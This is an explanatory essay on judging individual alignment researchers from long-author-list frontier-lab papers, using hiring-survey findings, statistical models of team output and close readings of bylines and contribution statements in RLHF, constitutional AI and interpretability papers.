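# Judging individual alignment researchers from frontier-lab team papers

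## What assessors need to know and what a team paper shows

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of it comes from the few companies that build the most capable models (the frontier laboratories), which tend to publish it in papers with long author lists. Anyone who hires alignment researchers, funds them or admits them to a training programme will eventually have to judge one person by work that twenty or fifty people did together.

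An assessor might receive a job application from someone in the middle of the author list of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues. For that paper, 26 people at the AI company Anthropic broke down the internal activity of one of the company's commercial models into parts. On the front page, the first two names have an asterisk, which is explained as "Core Contributor" in the web version and "Equal contribution" in a later one, and the last name is the person to contact. For the other 23 people, the page gives only a name and an employer. An appendix lists who did what, from infrastructure to diagrams, but even a perfect list of tasks would mainly help with one of the three things an assessor might want to know.

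### Credit, ability and added value

Credit is how much of this result the person is responsible for. Ability is how good they are at research, or at some part of it, regardless of what happened on this project. Added value is the work that would get done only if they had the new job or grant.

Credit, ability and added value are easy to confuse. An engineer who writes a tool on which every later experiment depends deserves plenty of credit, but the tool is weak evidence of unusual ability if any decent engineer could have written it. A brilliant researcher who joins a month before publication and fixes one plot deserves little credit, and the assessor learns almost nothing about the researcher's ability from that work. Added value also depends on who else is in the group. A very strong experimenter may change little in a group that already has five of them, while a merely solid one may rescue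 a group that has none.

A hiring manager needs to know how much a candidate would add to a particular team, given its gaps. Hiring the wrong person wastes a salary and, probably worse, senior colleagues' time. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs newer alignment researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees described senior people who can each mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, and organisations that look for hires who need little supervision because they can't risk mistakes. Rejecting a good candidate leaves experiments undone, but the manager seldom hears how the applicant does elsewhere and so rarely notices the mistake. Managers in that position would probably err towards rejecting candidates.

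A funder also cares about added value, but often without a team around the applicant to supply whatever is missing. Someone who ran excellent experiments on a problem that a colleague chose may struggle with a year's money and no colleague. The funder has to ask, too, whether the work would go ahead without the grant. A wrong yes costs the money and perhaps a year of the applicant's career, though a short first grant with an option to renew caps the loss. A wrong no may end a line of work that nobody else was going to pursue. (A funder who gives prizes for past work is in a different position and really does need to know about credit.)

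Fellowship programmes mostly need to judge how able an applicant will be after some months of mentoring. A mistaken acceptance uses up a mentor's place, but a mistaken rejection can harm the applicant well beyond the loss of that place, by making later rejections more likely. According to MATS Research, employers now give the most weight to having worked with someone directly or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust, above credentials, interviews and even publications. A fellowship is one of the few ways for an outsider to get that kind of evidence.

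### Four kinds of research and the work inside them

People who write alignment papers can do very different work from day to day. Many of the papers an assessor will read use one of four methods.

In **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, people compare answers from a language model, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one part of post-training, the set of methods that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. RLHF requires a lot of software, as well as recruiting and instructing raters to provide preference data. It also requires experimental judgement, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model can learn to score well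 on it while getting worse. Lambert estimates that teams training language models have tens to hundreds of people and spend millions of dollars on data and computing.

**Constitutional training** replaces part of the human feedback with written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers using about ten principles, then trained it on the rewrites. They then had a model pick the better of two answers under a principle, and used those choices where RLHF would use human judgements of harm, but kept human labels for helpfulness. Although the idea can be explained in a page, the paper has 51 authors, and its contribution statement lists pretraining, reinforcement learning software, sampling and maintaining the computing cluster before research and writing.

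A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that rewrites a model's internal activity (its activations) as a sum of a few "features" from a very large stock. Researchers hope each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in code. The largest of the three that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active at any one token (a word or piece of a word). Training at that size takes a lot of engineering. The team had to collect and shuffle huge stores of activations, spread the training over many chips and build tools for browsing millions of features. Someone then had to check whether a feature meant what it seemed to mean, which is slower, analytical work. Templeton and colleagues say they have no ground truth to optimise, only a proxy for interpretability, so the results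 depend heavily on the judgement of whoever looks at the output.

**Model evaluations** test what a model can do, or how it behaves under stated conditions. Someone has to decide what is worth measuring, write the tasks, arrange for people or other models to grade the answers, and build software to run it all. In Bai and colleagues' paper, for example, models had come to pick the better answer in well over 90% of an existing set of 221 comparisons, so the team wrote 217 harder ones. They also told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and they believe this change helps explain why the gap in harmlessness between two of their models was much smaller than in their earlier work. The person who writes the graders' instructions can affect the result, but few readers of a byline would think to look for that person.

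Each of these methods also requires writing and management, and a person may be very good at either without being good at running experiments. Whether that matters depends on the job being filled.

### Which abilities employers find scarce

The employers in the MATS Research interviews were short of senior people who can supervise others. They also wanted "research taste", the skill of choosing problems, scoping projects and setting priorities without constant guidance, which MATS Research describes as perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive. Demand is currently higher for "Iterators", who run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who open up new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI systems take over more of the day-to-day experimental work.

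Frontier companies separate research roles from the roles that put safety methods into production systems. They fill the production roles largely from their own staff, because the work takes senior software skills and knowledge of the company's code. Interviewees reported that experienced engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because they can tell when the generated code is bad. An applicant who did infrastructure work on a team paper may therefore have a skill that laboratories find hard to hire for, though it is a different skill from research taste.

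MATS Research acknowledges that its report is a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field. It also runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in the finding that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring. The forecasts deserve less weight than the reports of present needs. When a reader asked how well the predictions in an earlier report from 2024 had held up, the reply was that nobody had expressly checked.

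Other accounts agree on the main point. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, from BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, says the main difficulty is finding people who can own and lead work independently and who care about AI risk. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, describes a strong supply of young technical researchers but too few senior people to mentor them. These accounts are probably not independent, since the field is small and the same managers get asked repeatedly.

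In *Survey results* (2025), a survey of 38 leaders by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the profiles that employers found hardest to hire were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know the AI field. None of those is a research skill, but the survey covered all kinds of work on advanced AI. 80,000 Hours also reported that a short course or fellowship can be enough preparation for talented people, except in technical research. The list still suggests that the best researcher is not always the hire a group most needs. Similarly, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* says that research managers are hard to find and often need not be great researchers themselves.

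Taste and independence are hard to judge from a team paper. It describes the experiments the team ran, but usually not who proposed them or which bad ideas someone talked the group out of. Some of the people MATS Research interviewed thought that even three-month fellowship projects are often too short for a mentor to tell an independent researcher from one who executes well only under close supervision. An assessor who has only a byline has less evidence than a mentor and shouldn't expect to be able to tell.

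### What a correlation of 0.3 buys

Researchers who study hiring use *predictive validity* to mean the correlation between a selection measure and later performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. For example, if 100 applicants' scores have a middling correlation of 0.3 with how well they would do in the job, and both follow a bell curve, about 30 of the 50 higher scorers would be in the better half of performers. Choosing 50 applicants at random would give 25. The ten highest scorers would include about two of the ten best performers, compared with one if the ten were chosen at random. That improvement is valuable over many hires, but it leaves most of the uncertainty about any single applicant.

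The calculation requires a measure of later performance, which is hard to get in alignment research. Citations, promotions and a manager's opinion are all rough substitutes for the quality of the work.

Studies of selection programmes often report an *AUC* (area under the curve) instead, which is the chance that a random selected person scores higher on a measure than a random unselected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC can compare any two groups. For the better and worse halves of the 100 performers, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64. But when the groups are a programme's accepted and rejected applicants, the AUC measures how well a score reproduces the selectors' decisions, which may have been wrong.

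*Range restriction* is the distortion that comes from observing only the people who were selected. Suppose the employer hires its ten top scorers and later checks whether the score predicted anything among them. Because their scores are close together, the expected correlation within the group drops from 0.3 to about 0.13. With only ten people, a correlation that small can't be distinguished from zero, so the employer might discard a useful test. Everyone on the byline of a frontier laboratory's paper has passed that laboratory's hiring process, so a study of which authors later do best will tend to understate the importance of whatever the laboratory selected for.

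*Incremental validity* is how much a measure improves prediction beyond the measures already available. Suppose the example had a second score that also correlated at 0.3 with performance. If the two scores were unrelated, the best combination of them would correlate with performance at about 0.42. If they correlated with each other at 0.5, that figure would be only about 0.35. A laboratory's name on a CV and a warm reference from someone at the same laboratory probably overlap too, because the referee's opinion and the original job offer may rest on the same few people's judgement.

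## How much a team result can reveal about one member

A paper's quality depends on its authors, their laboratory and luck. Assigning a number to each lets an assessor calculate how much one good result should change their opinion of one author. The numbers here are assumptions chosen to simplify the arithmetic, but one of the conclusions barely depends on them.

### The arithmetic of one paper

Write the quality of a paper with *n* authors as

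quality = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + lab effect + luck

Each *a* is one member's ability, and each *w* is a weight for how much that person's ability affected the paper. The weights add up to 1, so the team contributes a weighted average of its members' abilities. A weight is near zero for work that any competent engineer would have done equally well, so it isn't a share of the credit. The lab effect covers things like computing, data and help from colleagues who aren't on the byline.

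Before reading the paper, the assessor is uncertain about every member. The usual measure of uncertainty is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose that members' abilities are independent of each other and each have variance 1, that the lab effect and luck together also have variance 1, and that everything follows a bell curve. Learning the paper's quality then removes this share of the uncertainty about member *i*:

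wᵢ² ÷ (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ² + 1)

Member *i*'s share is the variation in quality that comes from that member divided by the total variation. For a solo paper, the share is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. For two equal authors, each one's share is 0.25 ÷ 1.5, or about 17%. With 25 equal authors, each has a weight of 0.04 and a share of 0.0016 ÷ 1.04, or about 0.15%.

The last figure, 0.15%, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.04, because the share is the square of a correlation. If an employer ranked 100 applicants on evidence that weak, the top 50 would include about 26 of the 50 best performers, compared with 25 by chance.

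Real teams don't have equal weights. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, used 89,575 scientists' reports of what they did on their papers, and found that the activities fell into two broad roles, leading (directing and presenting the research) and supporting (data collection, analysis and discussion). Suppose a contribution statement shows that one of the 25 authors carried a weight of 0.3, and the other 24 shared the remaining 0.7 equally. The paper then removes about 8% of the uncertainty about the lead author, more than fifty times as much as with equal weights, and less than 0.1% for each of the others. An 8% cut corresponds to a correlation of 0.28, close to the 0.3 in the earlier hiring example.

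### How much the assumptions matter

The table repeats the calculation with a smaller and a larger allowance for the lab effect and luck. The last row adds members' abilities instead of averaging them, so every member has a weight of 1.

| Uncertainty removed about one person | Lab effect and luck: variance 0.5 | Variance 1 | Variance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo author | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| One of two equal authors | 25% | 17% | 10% |
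| One of 25 equal authors | 0.30% | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| Author with weight 0.3 among 25 | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| One of 25 equal authors, abilities adding up | 3.9% | 3.8% | 3.7% |

Adding the members' abilities together makes a large difference for big teams, because 25 abilities combined far outweigh luck. But even with no luck or lab effect, one paper can remove at most 4% of the uncertainty about one of 25 equal authors. The result would reveal the team's total ability exactly, but each author accounts for only one twenty-fifth of the variation in that total.

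*Teams* (Bonhomme, 2021) gives some evidence on which column and which rule are realistic. It estimates how much individual economists contributed to articles published between 1995 and 1999, using journal quality as the measure of output. Differences between authors explained 33% of the variation in solo articles, which matches the right-hand column. They explained 19% in articles with two authors and 14% in articles with three. Those shares cover all the authors together, so each author of a two-author article accounts for roughly 10%. Two authors produced 34% more than one author of the same calibre working alone, and three produced 44% more. Pure averaging would give no gain, and pure adding would give 100% and 200%. Small teams of economists seem to fall between the two, nearer to averaging, but this isn't enough to extrapolate confidently from three economists to 25 machine learning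 researchers.

The assumption of independent abilities is also doubtful, since good researchers tend to work together. If the abilities of the 25 equal authors correlated with each other at 0.3, the share removed would rise from 0.15% to about 8%, but it would be the same 8% for every author. The assessor would learn that the group is good, which may already have been clear from the laboratory's hiring, but would still have almost no way to choose between two of its members.

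### When one weak member holds back the rest

A brilliant colleague usually can't fully make up for a poor one. In *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) studied 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. They gave each person an index of citation impact that accounts for every co-author, and compared how people did alone and in different teams. Teamwork had a substantial advantage over solo work, but the advantage shrank as the gap between the members' indices grew. The members with lower indices predicted the team's impact better than those with higher ones. The team's impact was typically near the harmonic mean of the individual indices, which is the number of members divided by the sum of one over each index.

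If we leave aside the general advantage of teamwork, two authors with indices of 10 and 2 have an ordinary average of 6 and a harmonic mean of 2 ÷ (1/10 + 1/2), or about 3.3. Doubling the stronger author's index to 20 raises the harmonic mean only to 3.6, while doubling the weaker author's to 4 raises it to 5.7.

For small percentage changes, the weaker author of this pair has a weight of about 0.83 and the stronger about 0.17. With those weights in the earlier formula, one paper removes about 40% of the uncertainty about the weaker author and under 2% about the stronger, so a disappointing paper is poor evidence against its best author. This is an approximation, and it requires already knowing which author is weaker.

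An assessor can learn something about every author from a very good paper, because a harmonic mean can't be high if any member is extremely weak. If a pair scored 10 and luck played no part, each author's index must be at least 5. This minimum falls quickly as teams grow, and with 25 authors and the same score, one of them could have an index barely above 0.4.

The weaker person may not be the cause of the lower impact. A senior scientist may save the best ideas for the strongest collaborators and give a student a modest one, which would produce the same pattern. The harmonic mean also probably doesn't fit a project with a sharp division of labour, where an inexperienced person who draws the diagrams is unlikely to make the experiments worse.

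Bonhomme also found that a team's result isn't the simple sum of its members' abilities, but the economists he studied don't fit the harmonic mean either. He sorted authors into four types. When writing alone, the top type averaged 14.9 on his scale and the bottom type 0.6. Two top authors together averaged 23.3. A top author with a bottom one averaged 11.3, about ten times the harmonic mean of their solo scores. On those numbers, an unknown who publishes a good paper with a star may still be weak. Pairs that unequal were virtually non-existent in one version of his model, and he warns against confidence in the estimate for them. The harmonic pattern is the better default for small teams because it rests on far more data from many more fields, but an assessor shouldn't use it to infer that a junior author is strong from a paper with a famous partner.

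### Why it helps to change co-authors

Suppose someone writes ten papers, each with one equal co-author, under the first set of assumptions, with the lab effect and luck drawn anew for each paper. If the co-author is always the same person, the ten papers remove 42% of the uncertainty about either of them. If the co-author is different each time, they remove 67% of the uncertainty about the person who wrote all ten. With an unlimited number of papers, the figure for the fixed pair never exceeds 50%, because the assessor can learn their average ability exactly but nothing about the difference between them. The figure for the person who keeps changing co-authors approaches 100%, because the co-authors' abilities average out.

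Bonhomme likewise notes that if two people always work together, their individual contributions can't be separated, however much they produce. When one member replaces another and the rest of the team stays the same, the change in output estimates the difference between the two. Solo papers also help. If Chen has published alone and with Davis, Chen's solo work helps show what Davis added to their joint papers. The assessor can then use Davis's papers with other people to help judge those coauthors.

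Economists were well suited to this method because about three quarters of the articles in his main sample had a single author, and the contributions of nearly all 6,509 authors could in principle be separated. Before he corrected for luck, the method still overstated the importance of differences between authors by 33% for solo articles, 69% for two-author articles and 91% for three-author ones, because each person's good and bad luck was counted as ability. He had limited the sample to people with at least five articles in five years, and many applicants for alignment jobs have fewer.

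If someone only ever appears as one of 25 equal authors, it would take about 650 papers, with no co-author appearing twice, to reveal as much about that person as one solo paper. An assessor who also used the co-authors' other work could manage with fewer, but in practice a laboratory's papers share many authors.

TrueSkill, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel presented in *TrueSkill(TM)*, rates individual players on the Xbox Live gaming service from team results. It treats a team's skill as the sum of its members' skills and updates its estimates after each match. According to Microsoft Research, the system needs at least 12 games per player to identify skill in one-against-one matches and at least 91 when two teams of eight play each other, though the real number can be up to three times higher. A later version also uses each player's own score within the match and identifies a new player's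 skill much faster. Contribution statements could add similar information about individual researchers if they were accurate. Nothing could make up for the small number of papers, since a researcher might publish three in a year.

A long list of papers can still reveal little about a researcher who divided their time among many projects. Career-concerns theory, a branch of economics, studies how employers learn about people's abilities from results, and how people behave when they know they are being judged this way. Meyer (1994), in *The Dynamics of Learning with Team Production*, considered a firm that sees only the output of projects on which juniors and seniors work together. The firm learns less about the juniors and more about the seniors when juniors divide their time between two projects than when each junior stays on one.

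The signal model leads to the same conclusion. Suppose two projects each have their own senior, and abilities add up. With one junior on each project, the results remove a third of the uncertainty about every person. If both juniors instead split their time equally between the projects, the results remove only a sixth of the uncertainty about each junior but 42% of the uncertainty about each senior. This is because the juniors' help is identical on both projects, so any difference between the results comes from the seniors or from luck. Changing co-authors helps only if the person's own contribution stays large and the other people actually change. Two juniors who always move together are as hard to separate as before.

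People's choices also bias the comparison. Bonhomme's method assumes that people don't know how lucky a project will be when they join it. In a laboratory, staff can see which projects are going well and may ask to move onto them, and those who do will look better than they are. Spotting a promising project is a valuable skill, but it differs from making the project succeed. Teams that stay together are a selected group too. *Evidence for a Creative Dilemma Posed by Repeated Collaborations* starts from the idea that inventors who have had a hit tend to stick together and try to repeat it, and cites earlier studies in which the impact of a team's patents fell after a hit. A team's later papers may therefore disappoint because the first one was lucky.

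Changing co-authors does not remove a lab effect that stays the same across papers. Suppose that half of the combined variance of lab effect and luck is a permanent advantage of working at one lab. Even an unlimited number of papers with new co-authors there would then remove only a third of the uncertainty about one person, instead of all of it. Separating the person's effect from the lab's requires results from other labs, which is why studies of researchers who change employer are useful.

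### The failures that nobody publishes

Imagine two researchers who work alone. One has average ability, and the other is better by one standard deviation, which we'll call one point. Luck also has a standard deviation of one point, and both researchers publish only the projects that score at least one point above average. The average researcher's projects pass that bar 16% of the time, and the published ones average about 1.5 points above average. The better researcher's projects pass half the time, and the published ones average about 1.8. The two researchers differ by one point in ability, but their published work differs by less than 0.3 points.

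Success rates of 16% for the average researcher and 50% for the better one would easily distinguish them, but an assessor can't see those rates. Counting papers doesn't solve the problem, because ten attempts by the average researcher would produce about as many papers as three by the better one, and someone with a generous computing budget can make more attempts.

This doesn't affect the reading of any single paper whose quality the assessor can judge directly. The mistake is to treat the list of published papers as the whole record, and it flatters weaker researchers the most. A funder can ask an applicant how many projects they started in the past two years and what happened to each, although the answers are hard to check. (What to conclude when someone has published nothing at all is a separate problem.)

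### What citations leave out

All these calculations need a measure of quality, usually citations in large studies. Ahmadpoor and Jones report that their index is better than existing measures at predicting the outcomes of papers outside the sample and at characterising which scholars are elected to the US National Academy of Sciences. This is a good reason to prefer their index to a raw citation count. But citations and academy elections are both forms of recognition, so an index that mixed ability with reputation could perform well on both.

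Any advantage that follows a person from paper to paper will look like ability in this kind of analysis. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, split the impact of work in film, music, literature and science into a part due to luck and a part that depends only on the individual. A reply, *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020), argued that if the individual part reflects any ability, it is more likely the ability to market work than to produce better work. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) also warns against reading the individual part as ability, partly because experiments with cultural markets have shown that social dynamics can separate success from quality. It cites a study of grants in which applicants who narrowly won later received more than twice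 as much funding as those who narrowly lost, so two people of nearly equal merit could end up with very different records.

Citations also take years to build up, while the alignment paper on an applicant's CV may be a few months old. Even a widely cited paper may have done little to make any AI system safer.

The choice of outcome can even reverse the ranking. In the patent data behind *Two sides of the same coin*, teams with star inventors had higher technological impact but lower novelty. An employer who ranks applicants by citations could choose the wrong person to open up a new line of research.

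## What bylines and contribution statements disclose in four kinds of lab paper

The calculations so far need a weight for each author, and the obvious place to look for one is the paper. The byline gives the order of the names and often marks some of them with a symbol. Some papers also have a contribution statement, which lists who did which part of the work. How much these reveal varies a lot between papers on RLHF, constitutional training, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing (a newer method for working out how features inside a model affect each other), and even between papers from the same lab.

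### Primary authors and core contributors

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Human graders preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Nine of the paper's 20 authors have an asterisk marking them as "Primary authors", and a footnote identifies the last two names as the team leads. The front page gives no other information about who did what, so a reader can't tell from it whether a particular primary author designed the experiments, wrote the training software or ran the data collection, or what the other eleven authors did.

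Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers use more labels for contributors. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a more readable substitute for parts of a language model and used it to draw graphs of how features lead to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to one of Anthropic's commercial models. The two papers appeared on the same day with the same 27 authors. The first lists eight core contributors, and the second lists one of those eight as "Lead Contributor". Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations then replicated and extended the work in a joint write-up by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues on the website Neuronpedia. It lists 11 of its 18 authors as core contributors.

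The table compares these labels. Its last column uses the earlier formula, with a variance of 1 for lab effect and luck, and assumes that the labelled authors share 80% of the weight equally.

| Paper | Authors | Labelled authors | Label | Uncertainty removed about a labelled author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 20 | 9 (45%) | Primary author | 0.7% |
| Bai and colleagues | 51 | None | None | – |
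| Templeton and colleagues | 26 | 2 (8%) | Core Contributor | 12% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 27 | 8 (30%) | Core Contributor | 0.9% |
| Lindsey and colleagues | 27 | 8 (30%) | Lead or Core Contributor | 0.9% |
| Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues | 18 | 11 (61%) | Core Contributor | 0.5% |

The 80% is a guess, but other plausible figures give a similar pattern. "Core contributor" on a CV means much more when two people have the label than when eleven do, so an assessor should check how many others share it. The wording also matters, because "Core Contributor" compares the sparse-autoencoder paper's first two authors with the other 24, while "Equal contribution", the label in the version posted in May 2026, compares them only with each other.

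Core contributors also change quickly from one project to the next. Neither of the two core contributors to the 2024 sparse-autoencoder paper is a core contributor to the 2025 circuit-tracing papers. Of the eight people who are, seven were on the 2024 paper without a label and one is new. The first author of the team's main 2023 paper was listed fifth in 2024 and fourteenth in 2025. A hiring manager who used the 2024 labels to rank ability would have put seven of the next project's central people in the lower group. Perhaps some of them improved, the new project suited them better, or the team takes turns. The bylines don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that one label is a poor guide to who will be central to the next project.

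### Where a name comes in the order

The constitutional training paper by Bai and colleagues lists 38 of its 51 authors, from sixth place to forty-third, alphabetically by first name. Many readers assume that earlier names did more, but the order of these 38 doesn't show who contributed more.

The 2025 papers seem to order their bylines partly by rank and partly by alphabet. After the seven core contributors, the next six surnames run alphabetically from A to T. Two names later, a run of eight starts again at C and ends at Z. Eight names in random order would be alphabetical only about once in 40,000 tries, so these are probably tiers of some kind, but the bylines don't show what separates them. The last 20 names are in the same order in both papers, so the second byline adds no information about those people, even though developing a method and doing case studies with it are different kinds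 of work.

Templeton and colleagues didn't list their names alphabetically, and readers can check what the order means against their contribution statement. The statement mentions the authors in places 16 to 21 once each. The next two, in places 22 and 23, coordinated four of the paper's six main parts between them, and the last author led the project. Involvement falls along the byline and then jumps at the 22nd name, near the end, where the senior people are. A reader couldn't locate that jump from the names alone.

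Elsewhere in science, byline position is only a loose guide to an author's role. Xu and colleagues, who sorted authors into leading and supporting roles, found that leading authors were 10 to 20% more likely than average to hold positions such as first or corresponding author, while supporting authors were 5 to 10% less likely. Those differences are too small to identify any one person's role.

### Fifty-one authors and five researchers

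Bai and colleagues have no labels, but they do have a contribution statement. Sorting the authors by what it records about them gives this:

| Recorded work | Authors |
|---|---|
| Ideas, experiments or scoring for this paper | 5 |
| Shared systems: pretraining, reinforcement learning software, sampling, evaluation tools, data collection or the computing cluster | 22 |
| Only conversations in which the ideas developed | 5 |
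| Nothing | 19 |

The statement is very informative about the first and last authors. The last author developed the main ideas in discussion with three others and ran some of the initial experiments. The first author developed the method further, then designed and carried out most of the experiments. The two of them drafted the paper. An assessor would look harder at the last author for skill in choosing problems and at the first author for skill in running experiments. However, "developed the method further" doesn't make clear how much of the final method was the first author's idea.

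The 22 people who worked on shared systems are harder to assess. Bai and colleagues note that much of Anthropic's technical staff contributed to the training infrastructure, which presumably served many other projects too. Their work would have been just as good if constitutional training had failed, so the paper's success is almost no evidence about them, even though the project depended on them. An assessor would learn more by asking colleagues who used the infrastructure.

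For the 19 authors with no recorded work, the statement has only general phrases, such as "miscellaneous contributions and suggestions" during the writing. That could cover months of unlisted engineering or a few comments on a draft.

Suppose an assessor reads all this and gives the first and last authors a weight of 0.3 each, the other three researchers 0.08 each, and the remaining 46 authors equal shares of the remaining 0.16. Knowing the paper's quality then removes about 7.5% of the uncertainty about the first author, compared with 0.04% if all 51 had equal weights. For each of the 46, it removes about 0.001%. With the contribution statement, the paper is useful evidence about two people, and the assessor can ignore it for nearly everyone else.

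The largest gap in disclosure is about supervision. Bai and colleagues say who led the work on pretraining, reinforcement learning software and sampling, but not who supervised the research itself. The first author may have worked almost alone or met the last author every day, and the difference would matter a great deal to employers who want people able to work without much guidance.

### The most detailed statement

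Templeton and colleagues' contribution statement covers all 26 authors, and it differs from what the byline suggests. The first author's name appears about 15 times, almost always for engineering and for experiments on the training method, such as splitting the autoencoder across several chips. The statement doesn't list the first author among those who wrote or coordinated the paper's sections. The fourth author, who has no label, appears about 25 times, for work including measuring how training scales, building tools, leading the experiments on steering the model with features, and writing.

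Ranking people by these counts would be a mistake, because one mention might stand for several months of work on the training code and another for tidying up a plot. The counts do show that an interpretability paper's first author may be mainly an engineer. A funder who wants someone to study features should look at different people on this byline than a laboratory that wants someone to scale up training.

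A few lines give direct evidence of research taste, which team papers seldom provide. The second author argued for regularly running a standard set of training runs, so that the team could compare every experiment with the same baseline and notice when something had broken. The fifth author proposed a change to how training penalises active features after testing it in a related setting, and the first two authors confirmed that it helped. The team describes that change as one of its bigger improvements. In an interview, an assessor can ask why the idea seemed promising and what else the candidate considered.

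Contribution statements don't name who proposed the ideas that didn't work. Templeton and colleagues mention trying a penalty based on the tanh function, which improved the measures they were tracking but made the features harder to interpret. A year later, Ameisen and colleagues used a tanh penalty in *Circuit Tracing*, together with a different way of deciding when a feature is active, and found that the combination modestly beat the alternatives. Whoever pushed for tanh in 2024 may have been early, or may just have been wrong about that project, but readers can't credit or blame them because that year's contribution statement doesn't identify them.

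The contribution statement is among its vaguest on the work most relevant to alignment, the search that found features related to deception, power-seeking and other dangers. One sentence credits the search to eight people, four of whom appear nowhere else in the statement. Suppose one of those four applies to a fellowship. The selectors can't tell from the statement which features the applicant found, whether the applicant used other people's tools and prompts, or who decided that a feature represented deception rather than something that tends to occur alongside it. The applicant could answer these questions in ten minutes, ideally with the feature open on a screen.

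The contribution statement is generally more useful for finding who worked on each part of the paper than for measuring how much each person contributed. It lists the writers of each section, so an assessor can read what a candidate helped to write. It also lists who made the interactive feature browser and many of the diagrams, which the assessor can examine. The code that shuffled the training data isn't available to examine, though it may have been harder to produce. A candidate whose work can't be seen isn't weaker for that, but the assessor will need other evidence to judge it.

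The reference list can help a reader judge people in the middle of the byline. The fifteenth author had earlier been the first of three authors on a paper about a variant of the same technique, and the eleventh had been the first of five on an independent sparse-autoencoder paper. Under the equal-weights model, each of those small papers is far better evidence about its first author than the 26-author paper is, even without extra credit for being listed first.

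### Who wrote the test

Even a paper with a contribution statement can easily leave out who did specific work on evaluations. Bai and colleagues name ten people who worked on the evaluation software, one who built the system for combining prompts and scores, and one who worked on harmlessness scores. They don't identify who wrote the 217 harder comparisons or the new instructions for crowdworkers. An employer hiring someone to design evaluations would most want to find those people.

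Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors using a screening test, and their results depended heavily on those people's judgement. The front page doesn't show who designed the test. The acknowledgements thank two people who weren't authors for pointing out that an automatic measure of truthfulness exaggerated the gains of some of the models. This is striking evidence of their skill, because noticing that a measurement is misleading may be the most valuable thing an evaluator can do.

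Templeton and colleagues give more detail, naming the author who tested whether features respond only to the right concept, the two who supported that work and the two who guided it. A different author ran the automated ratings of how interpretable the features were. A statement this detailed would let an employer shortlist candidates for evaluation work. When the statement is vaguer, the best substitute is probably to ask applicants for the tasks, scoring guides or instructions they wrote. Those documents are short, and an experienced evaluator can judge them without access to the model.

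### The same job can earn authorship or thanks

Labs differ on which work makes someone an author. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI thanked twelve people who were not listed as authors, ten for infrastructure, along with the whole supercomputing team, and two for designing the main diagram. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues listed the people who ran the computing cluster as authors, and Templeton and colleagues listed people whose recorded work was largely on diagrams or software tools.

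Anthropic's papers have also varied in whom they list as authors. The 2022 constitutional training paper listed many of the people who worked on pretraining. The 2024 sparse-autoencoder paper instead thanked the pretraining, finetuning and systems teams collectively, as did the 2025 circuit-tracing paper. Ameisen and colleagues also thanked someone for training the sparse autoencoders behind one of their case studies. Training sparse autoencoders had been the main work of the 2024 paper's first two authors.

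An engineer might be credited on a dozen papers at one laboratory and two at another for much the same work. Counting papers would therefore be an especially bad way to compare people who built infrastructure. If a candidate describes important work on a project but isn't on its byline, the assessor should read the acknowledgements before suspecting exaggeration.

Individual contributions are even harder to judge when a paper comes from several organisations. The joint circuit-tracing write-up by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describes its authors as researchers from five organisations, but the byline doesn't match names with employers. Readers can look up where each person works, but not which organisation supplied the computing or who coordinated the others.

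### How far to trust a contribution statement

Outsiders can't check most of what a contribution statement contains, but they can check whether the paper is consistent with itself, and it often isn't. Bai and colleagues credit someone who isn't an author with work on data, and thank three of their own authors in the acknowledgements as if they weren't authors. Ouyang and colleagues thank one of their contractors twice. The citation entry that Templeton and colleagues ask readers to copy omits four of the 26 authors, all of whom helped find the safety-related features. A database built from that entry would leave the paper off their records.

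These slips suggest that nobody compared the lists carefully before publication, but none of them shows that a description of anyone's work is false. An assessor shouldn't conclude much from a missing name, and should be slow to accuse a candidate whose account differs from the statement on a detail.

Larger errors in contribution statements probably give people too much credit rather than too little. Inventing a major contribution would be risky, because co-authors can read the statement before it appears. (People describing their own share in conversation don't face that check, and they tend to claim too much.) But the main authors can easily add a colleague's name to a list, and leaving it out might cause a quarrel. The smallest contributions are therefore probably in long lists of names after a single verb, like the list of eight people who found safety features. Short sentences with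 one name and a specific task are more trustworthy.

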